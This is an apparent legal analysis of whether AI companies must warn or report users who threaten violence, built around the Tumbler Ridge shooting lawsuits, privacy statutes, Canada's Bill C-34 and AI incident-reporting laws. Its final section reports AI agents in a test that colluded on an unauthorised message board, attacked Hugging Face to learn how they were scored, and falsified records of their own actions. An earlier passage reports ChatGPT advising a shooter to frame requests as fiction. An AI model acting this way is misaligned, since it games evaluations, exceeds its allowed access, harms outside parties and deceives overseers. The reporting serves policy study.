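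The *Tarasoff* majority's rule also covers dangers that a professional should have noticed, so it would give companies less incentive to avoid looking for threats. But it suits therapists better than chatbot companies, because therapists have professional standards and AI companies have barely begun to publish theirs. A company liable for every danger it should have noticed would also have a strong reason to scan all its users' conversations, including those of people who use a chatbot because they want privacy.

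Liability could also lead companies to report too many people. A victim's family can sue over a missed threat, but an innocent user can't easily sue over a mistaken referral they never learn about. Section 43.92 protects therapists from liability once they have tried to tell the victim and the police. If AI companies had the same protection, the cautious choice would be to report nearly every alarming conversation to the police, even though most come from users who pose no threat.

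Companies have other reasons to keep monitoring users. They need to catch fraud and child abuse, they don't want their products associated with massacres, and monitoring can help them defend against a product liability claim. A large company is unlikely to stop monitoring altogether. The danger is greater for small companies, and for borderline cases like the one OpenAI's staff debated in June 2025, where an honest written assessment could become the plaintiffs' best evidence.

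### Whether the duty continues after a case is closed

Failing to report a user doesn't by itself give a company a new duty. But if OpenAI had a duty in June 2025, it is hard to see why it should have ended when managers closed the case. The company still had the messages, and a warning could have been useful until the day of the attack. In *Tarasoff*, about two months passed between Poddar's threat and the killing, and the court treated the therapists' continuing failure to warn as a possible breach.

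Even if OpenAI had no duty in June, later information could have created one. If staff had discovered her second account, they would have known that a user they had banned for describing gun violence was back and asking about weapons. A looser referral threshold, by contrast, changes the company's opinion of the old messages without adding any facts about the user. OpenAI has said it would refer the June case under its newer criteria, but the plaintiffs may get little use from this statement in court. Federal courts generally don't admit later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, since admitting them would discourage defendants from making them.

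Doe's case tests whether a company has a continuing duty before anyone has been killed. Her former partner faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and she expected his release. In her *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency order, she asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI block his account, check for new ones and tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT. She also asked that the company, under certain conditions, notify the police and any other potential victims named in his chats. Such an order could help a potential victim avoid harm, which damages after a shooting cannot do, but it would make OpenAI responsible for watching one man for as long as the order lasted.

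### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Edelson PC filed the first seven suits on 29 April 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed more suits on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the police and that the choice belonged to Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision, and said that OpenAI's investigators do not report to Lehane.

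A jury's view of the decision would depend partly on who made it. If a public affairs executive overruled the investigators, jurors could more easily believe that the company was protecting its reputation. If safety managers weighed the messages and disagreed with the investigators, the decision would look more like a mistaken judgement. OpenAI could owe a duty in either case.

OpenAI first tried to move the cases out of California. On 2 September it asked the court to dismiss the original seven so that they could be heard in British Columbia, according to an updated NPR story preserved by Stealth Edit Watch, a site that tracks changes to news articles. It relied on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that allows a judge to dismiss a case that a foreign court is better placed to hear. Dozens of similar motions had followed by 18 September, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court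 to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI argued that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the cases raise questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

The argument is stronger for evidence about the police than for evidence about OpenAI. The officers who visited the family are in Canada, but OpenAI, which decided not to call the police, has its headquarters in San Francisco. Whether that decision was negligent depends heavily on what happened there.

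British Columbia has also chosen to sue in California, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the province's interests require a Canadian trial. Bot Mutiny dates that suit, against OpenAI and Altman, to October 2026, although the province had announced it on 21 September. The province's aims differ from the families'. In July the Government of British Columbia (2026) said it would seek support for rebuilding the community, including a new school. Before the province filed, kylaleelawyer noted in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the attorney general had compared the planned action to the province's litigation against opioid manufacturers to recover public costs. The province must persuade the court that OpenAI should pay for a public building as well as compensate the people it allegedly failed to protect.

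OpenAI's argument that it lacks a therapist's "special duty to warn" became widely known on 7 December. Bot Mutiny reports that the company filed its motion that day, but *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company filed it weeks earlier and that a less redacted version became public on the 7th. The second account is more likely because it explains why the filing appeared just after a judge had rejected broad secrecy for the chats.

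At this stage a judge normally assumes that a complaint's factual allegations are true, as the judges in *Tarasoff* did. OpenAI's refusal counts may therefore matter less now than they would at trial, although a judge can sometimes consider documents that a complaint relies on, such as the chat logs. The motion will succeed on the duty question only if OpenAI owed the victims no duty even on the facts alleged.

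### What Canadian law could change

British Columbia's law could matter even if the cases stay in San Francisco, because an American judge may decide that it governs deaths in the province. Canadian judges decide whether to recognise a new duty of care using the test in the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Cooper v. Hobart* (2001). They ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the parties' relationship was close enough to make a duty fair, and then whether wider policy reasons count against it. California's test also considers policy last, but Canadian judges have more room to recognise a new kind of relationship because they consider closeness directly.

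Canada has no general duty to protect strangers either. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), its Supreme Court held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to people a drunk guest injured on the road. A bar can owe such a duty when a customer it served drives drunk, partly because it profits from the drinking and can monitor its customers. The plaintiffs could compare the bar to OpenAI, which also earns money from its users and can see signs of danger. OpenAI could reply that alcohol makes a driver dangerous, while the parties dispute whether ChatGPT made this user more dangerous than she already was.

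In 1998, an Ontario judge held Toronto's police liable for failing to warn women in one neighbourhood about a serial rapist. The decision favours potential victims more than *Tarasoff* did in its treatment of the police, but it concerned a small group at known risk and a public body whose job was to protect them. OpenAI is a private company, and in June 2025 it may not have known which town was in danger.

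kylaleelawyer argues that Canadian law already recognises a duty to warn for those who create or control a source of danger, but that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has one in these circumstances. Canadian law might therefore make a duty easier to establish without making it certain.

The families could still be worse off under British Columbia law. The province's Family Compensation Act sharply limits what relatives can recover when a child is killed, and six of the eight dead were children. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering, which could limit what survivors with severe injuries recover. OpenAI could lose the argument about duty in British Columbia and still pay much less than it would after losing in California.

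### The Florida State University lawsuits and the rulings so far

OpenAI faces similar claims over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, but its defence is different. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it told a federal court that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had read the user's messages and debated calling the police. If a company is liable only for ignoring what its employees know, the Florida plaintiffs have a much weaker failure-to-warn claim, even if ChatGPT did more to help the gunman.

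The FSU shooting plaintiffs' claims about ChatGPT as a product don't depend on anyone at OpenAI having read the gunman's chats. A widow whose husband died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT helped plan it, and she has argued that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A free-speech defence fits a claim about what ChatGPT told the gunman better than a claim about what OpenAI failed to tell the police. A survivor brought a separate federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

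A ruling in Florida would not settle the Tumbler Ridge cases, because negligence law varies by state. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff*, even for a psychiatrist. If Florida's judges are reluctant to make a psychiatrist warn a patient's victim, they may be even more reluctant to make a chatbot company do so.

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether an AI company has a duty to warn people whom a user may hurt. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. On 13 April, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed a suit by Soelberg's estate against OpenAI to proceed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The reported dispute was about whether the family could pursue that case alongside another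 in state court, not whether OpenAI should have warned his mother.

The Tumbler Ridge judge could also leave the question undecided, because a federal judge may rule on where a case belongs before considering its merits. If OpenAI wins its motions to have the cases heard in British Columbia, a Canadian court may have to decide whether the company should have called the police.

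## Statutes that permit or require reports of threats

American and Canadian statutes currently generally allow but do not require companies to report threats of violence. Judges have not yet decided whether AI companies must warn people whom their users threaten, but a legislature could settle this by statute.

### Emergency exceptions in privacy law

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US federal law, restricts when service providers may disclose the contents of messages they carry or store for the public. Its exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury covers only disclosures to a "governmental entity", and the provider must believe in good faith that the danger requires disclosure "without delay". A provider that was wrong about the danger can still have acted lawfully, because the exception depends on what the provider believed at the time.

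This exception fits an immediate threat, such as a man saying he will shoot his wife tonight, better than one that develops over months. OpenAI's reviewers found no imminent planning in the Tumbler Ridge user's messages in June 2025, so a cautious lawyer could have advised that the exception didn't apply. The company might still have relied on the separate exception for disclosures made with a user's consent, by arguing that she consented when she accepted its privacy policy.

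The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body. A company that wants to warn police abroad may therefore have to go through an American agency. This may be why OpenAI gave the Brazilian farmer's messages to the FBI.

Canada's main federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, has a broader emergency exception. A company may disclose personal information without consent to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's "life, health or security", so it could warn the potential victim as well as the police. But it must promptly tell the user about the disclosure in writing. This gives an innocent user a chance to explain, though it also gives a dangerous user a reason to act sooner.

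The company does not have to tell the user if it relies on a different exception. Under that exception, it may give information to a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

### The sealing order of 3 December

It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act protects conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI relied on the Act when it asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to seal the Tumbler Ridge user's chats. Corley found that the company had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that OpenAI cannot consent to disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny.

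Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computer storage. An email provider carries messages between people, but a ChatGPT user writes to a program that OpenAI runs. OpenAI is therefore arguably the recipient, and the Act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure. The Act also protects material that customers store with a company, but only if the company isn't authorized to read it to provide services other than storage or processing. OpenAI reviews chats for abuse, which could make that protection harder to claim.

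Corley was deciding whether OpenAI had given specific, compelling reasons to override the public's usual access to court records, and she found that it had not. She did not rule that the Act can never apply to a chatbot, and another judge could reach a different view after fuller argument. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, American companies will have more freedom to report their users than the emergency exception suggests, and people who confide in a chatbot will have less federal protection than people who send an email.

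Corley also rejected OpenAI's "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as observing that the motions had been pending for over a month and no one in the province had asserted a privacy interest. She called the blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations.

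The plaintiffs also asked Corley to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a troubled minor are a central issue in the cases.

### Child abuse material as a model

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. The law also shields providers from most lawsuits over their reports, unless they acted maliciously or recklessly.

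OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, covering 126,226 pieces of content. In the following three months, the company made a little over two police referrals a day.

Companies can report child abuse material on this scale because the evidence is often complete when they find it. Possessing such an image is a crime, so if its digital fingerprint matches a known file, the company doesn't have to predict what the user will do. A violent message to a chatbot is usually lawful, and its importance depends on what the writer does later. Some child abuse reports also require judgement, for example when an image is new or an adult seems to be grooming a child, but the reviewer is mostly judging something that has already happened.

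Congress made the same distinction even in the child abuse statute. A provider must report an apparent offence, but may choose whether to report facts suggesting that someone is planning one.

A threat law with similar fines and legal protection could push companies to report nearly everything. If a missed threat could bring a fine of $850,000 and each extra report cost $50 in staff time, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of a fine was higher than 1 in 17,000. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by fining only knowing and wilful failures, as the child abuse statute does, but a company that honestly misjudged a threat would face no fine.

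Corley's finding could also affect the duty to report child abuse. That duty applies to the same two kinds of service as the Stored Communications Act, those that carry messages and those that store or process customers' data. If courts decide that ChatGPT is neither, OpenAI could argue that it no longer has to report child abuse it finds on ChatGPT, although it would have strong reasons to keep doing so.

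### Why a duty to search is harder to impose

The child abuse statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for illegal files. A law that required this could conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable government searches. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that scans its own service for its own reasons, but it can apply if the government requires the scanning.

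In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways gave their workers. Federal regulations required some of the tests and encouraged others, so the Court did not treat them as purely private. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a man for child sexual exploitation and reported him. A federal appeals court held that the duty to report what they found did not make the companies government agents, because the law did not require them to search.

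If Congress ordered OpenAI to search every chat for violent intentions, a defendant could therefore argue that the government had searched his messages without a warrant. A judge who agreed might exclude the messages from his trial, along with any evidence police found through them. Police may search without a warrant in some emergencies, but they need a reason to suspect danger in the particular place they search, and a scan of more than a billion people's conversations would start without such a reason.

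In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court rejected the argument that people give up their privacy in email by sharing it with a company. The government could make the same argument about chatbots, but users can respond that their conversations are at least as personal as email.

A law that covered only threats that a company's staff already knew about would largely avoid the Fourth Amendment problem. But companies could then reduce their duties by reading fewer conversations, as they could if a court created a duty to warn.

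### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is "likely to take place". The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't identify the member state, it must inform the authorities in the country where it is established, Europol, or both. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

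Article 18 doesn't mention chatbots, so whether it applies to them depends on what counts as hosting. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps messages and uploaded files in a history that the user can reopen, which fits the definition fairly well. OpenAI could argue that people use ChatGPT to get answers and that storing their messages is incidental. That argument is stronger for a temporary chat that doesn't appear in the user's history.

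OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers at least part of its business. The reports don't prove that ChatGPT is a hosting service, because other kinds of online intermediary must publish them too. Article 18 probably covers saved chats, but a court or regulator would have to confirm it.

If it does, OpenAI's investigators need a lower referral threshold for European cases than the one in the company's April 2026 policy. A user in Germany who described a shooting planned for next spring might not pose an imminent risk, but the crime could still be "likely to take place". The article also applies once the service suspects a crime, even if it has not found the threat credible. A violent fantasy would still usually fall outside the article because it gives no reason to suspect a crime.

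The Act forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users or look for illegal activity. Like the American child abuse statute, it therefore applies to what a company learns and leaves the company considerable control over how much it learns.

### What Canada has proposed since Tumbler Ridge

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The government resisted pressure to make companies report threats to the police, according to *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), an analysis by a Canadian law professor. The bill would instead make chatbot companies publish their policies on police referrals and direct dangerous users to sources of help. The table compares those two requirements with the request American prosecutors made in December.

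| | Bill C-34: crisis help | Bill C-34: published policy | American prosecutors' letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure someone | The company operates a regulated service | A serious threat |
| Deadline | Immediately | When it submits its digital safety plan | None reported |
| Who receives the information | The user | The regulator and the public | Police or a mental health crisis team |
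| Maximum penalty | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater; C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences | The same general penalties | None |
| Protection for the company | A defence if it took due care to comply | The same defence | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Before a parliamentary committee | Before a parliamentary committee | A voluntary request |

The due-care defence would protect a company accused of breaking the proposed law, but not necessarily one that wrongly reported an innocent user. Companies would therefore still need to rely on an exception in privacy law.

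Section 51 of the bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. Geist calls this the "direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge". The requirement resembles the crisis protocols in American companion-chatbot laws, but it covers an intention to hurt someone else as well as the suicide and self-harm covered by California's protocol.

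Section 51 might not have changed much in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already suggested professional help to the shooter more than 500 times. An immediate conversation with a trained person could have helped more than those suggestions, but the shooter could have declined it. Section 51 also would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone else.

Section 58 would make companies' published policies more useful to outsiders. Companies would have to disclose their criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious bodily harm, as well as how many notifications they made and in what circumstances. Google and xAI could no longer leave users to infer a referral policy from a general privacy clause. But the words "if any" would allow a company to have no process, provided it disclosed that.

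A company might still feel pressure to adopt one. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Even if a company could ignore the guidelines without being fined, a victim's lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

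The bill also provides for a later review of whether companies should have a duty to notify the police. Geist describes it as a five-year review. The international law firm DLA Piper, in *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), says the first review of the whole law is due within three years of its coming into force, and later reviews every five years after that.

### Which chatbots the bill would cover

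The bill defines a chatbot service partly by whether it *can* simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Geist argues that this includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though many people use them only for work. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a guide by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, a service would also need to have enough users or pose a significant risk of harm. The government has not yet set the number of users.

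The bill exempts private messaging on social media and other online services, but not conversations with a regulated chatbot. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues in an *Epoch Times* article that companies would have to monitor every chat to find those that section 51 requires them to interrupt. Neilson also expects companies to send the police false alarms out of caution, which would give officers messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

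Neilson is right that a company can't interrupt the dangerous conversations without checking the others. Section 51 is hard to reconcile with the government's assurance that the bill wouldn't require services to proactively monitor all harmful content. But software could check and interrupt a chat without any person reading it, which is much less intrusive than giving the chat to the police.

The argument about false alarms is weaker because the bill sets no penalty for failing to make a referral, so its large fines don't directly give a company a reason to make more referrals. Parliament could change that by adding a duty to report. Such a duty would face a constitutional test under section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on rights, explains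 that a law authorising a search of private information must intrude no more than reasonably necessary.

### The dispute over a Canadian duty to report

In June, Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed Bill C-34 but objected that it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the province had asked for this requirement after learning that OpenAI had decided not to refer the shooter.

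A law requiring reports of "violent content" would need to define that term much more narrowly, because novels and news stories contain violence too. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, thought a reporting law was possible but called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

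*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that a legal duty would encourage companies to send the police many ambiguous cases. Officers already have large amounts of digital evidence to examine, and they would have to find the context that the companies lacked. This is a serious objection to a broad duty, but a referral can be useful because the police may already have that context, as they did in Tumbler Ridge.

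Parliament could limit the duty to report to cases where trained staff have concluded that a threat is credible and imminent. Companies could then not stay silent after reaching that conclusion, but OpenAI denies that its reviewers reached it in June 2025. To cover the Tumbler Ridge decision, a law would have needed either a lower threshold or a penalty for misjudging the evidence. Both would lead companies to report more people who pose no threat.

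In September, British Columbia also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Criminal penalties might make companies build safer chatbots, but they would not by themselves specify when a company should call the police or which force to call.

Bill C-34 is unlikely to affect companies soon. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in the form it wants, but many rules depend on regulations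 that do not exist yet. DLA Piper expects the changes to take several years to come into force.

### The American prosecutors' letters

On 3 December, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, including the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 21 signatories included all five New York City district attorneys and the chief prosecutors of Denver and Seattle. They asked to meet company officials. They also asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.

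ABC News reports that the prosecutors also want chatbots to withhold information that could help someone build an untraceable gun or avoid a background check. If a user shows an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, the prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role play. This addresses a weakness *Mother Jones* reported in September, that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to present her requests as fiction. Companies would also have to publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

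The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to harm others. OpenAI said in its April policy that it notifies police of imminent and credible risks. The complaint is therefore too strong if "mandatory" means required by the company's own rules, but fairer if it means enforceable by someone outside the company.

The letters carry no penalty, but a prosecutor's request can have more influence on a company than most other people's. If companies began searching chats because prosecutors asked them to, a defence lawyer might cite the letters as evidence of government encouragement, a factor in the Supreme Court's decision in *Skinner*. A general request to many companies is much weaker evidence than a federal regulation, especially when the companies already search chats for their own reasons.

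## Reporting incidents in which the AI system is the danger

Legislators have been more willing to require AI companies to report what their models do than what their users plan. California and the European Union already require some reports of harm involving AI systems, and New York will from 1 January 2027. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools with little human direction) attacked the company Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI. California officials said the state's law did not require a report of the attack.

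### What counts as an incident in California

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what could happen, but a critical safety incident mostly by what has already happened. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. The fourth, a model's deception of its own developer, does not, but it counts only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Pilots can report near-collisions so that others learn from them, but SB 53 usually doesn't cover near misses with AI models.

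Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent. The shorter deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents. A developer would have to report within 24 hours if its model had escaped control, injured one person and was about to injure another, but not if a user promised to shoot someone the next day.

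The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing public ones is optional.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, so Californians may learn how many incidents occurred but not whose models were involved. The penalty of up to $1 million applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so.

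SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, although that definition has caused the most trouble so far.

### New York's shorter deadline and the risk of a federal override

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, the amendments bring the law closer to California's. They also give New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules.

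The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only the state can enforce the law. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that it gives private individuals no right to sue.

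The amendments may have removed New York's broadest protection. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of a developer's controls, as long as the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A company would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face attack fell outside that wording than outside California's.

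Congress could override both states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state's statute. In September, Pho reported in Mission Local that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53. The guide treats the law as fully in force.

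### The European Union's broader definition

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, a company that provides such a model must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

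A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death can therefore be enough to trigger the duty to report, even if the model has not escaped anyone's control. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

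"Without undue delay" is vague, so a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

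### A shooter, a break-in and a dangerous capability

The table shows how the three laws apply to a user planning a shooting, a model that breaks into an outside company's systems without hurting anyone, and a dangerous capability that testers discover before a model's release.

| Facts | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user plans a shooting | No report | No report | No report before an attack; possibly within ten days if people die and the model contributed |
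| A model breaks into a company | No report, according to the state; arguable if the model deceived its developer | Probably the same as California | Within five days under the code, if the breach is serious |
| Testers find a dangerous capability | No incident report; the developer must summarise some risk assessments | Probably similar to California | No incident report; the developer sends the AI Office a safety report by release |

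Like the warehouse shooting in the earlier example, the Tumbler Ridge case falls outside SB 53 because a person carried out the attack, and ChatGPT neither escaped control nor helped with a weapon of mass destruction. The law also does not cover risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which could exclude much ordinary advice about guns. Even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, the 24-hour rule would not have applied, because nothing the law counts as an incident had happened yet.

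A company might have to report a similar attack in Europe. It would have to decide whether its chatbot had indirectly led to the deaths, the same question that OpenAI and the plaintiffs dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Any report would go to a regulator of AI models after the killings, so it could only help to prevent later attacks.

A dangerous capability is harder to classify. If testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but nobody has made one, there is no incident. SB 53 does require a large developer to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its *internal* use of a model. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. If the nerve-agent danger would arise only from outside users, and the company shelves the model, state officials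 may never learn of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. On the evening of 8 July, an agent set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day.

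Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how it was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers. They attacked an outside company because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately, a check that OpenAI does not seem to have built.

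Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, so it must have noticed the intrusion without OpenAI identifying itself as the source. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), about nine days after the attack ended. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, which raises the question of why testing continued.

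The damage was modest for an attack of this size. Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers both. The outside report is good evidence about the agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's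 models.

The report is much weaker evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR also admits that it made some judgement calls knowing that it might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. An investigator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be gentle, and METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure. We can't tell from the report when OpenAI's staff first understood what was happening, or whether they should have warned Hugging Face sooner.

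### Whether California should have received a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is clearly right for most of the definition. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody had died or been physically injured, and the five datasets were worth less than $1 billion.

The part about deception is less clear. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for evaluations, because it covers only tests designed to elicit this kind of deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

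OpenAI has a better argument about catastrophic risk, because the deception must show that this risk has materially increased, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to kill people or wreck an economy. But hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack nobody had ordered, while some altered the evidence. A regulator could reasonably take this as a sign that a far more harmful attack had become more likely. The office has read the law narrowly, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

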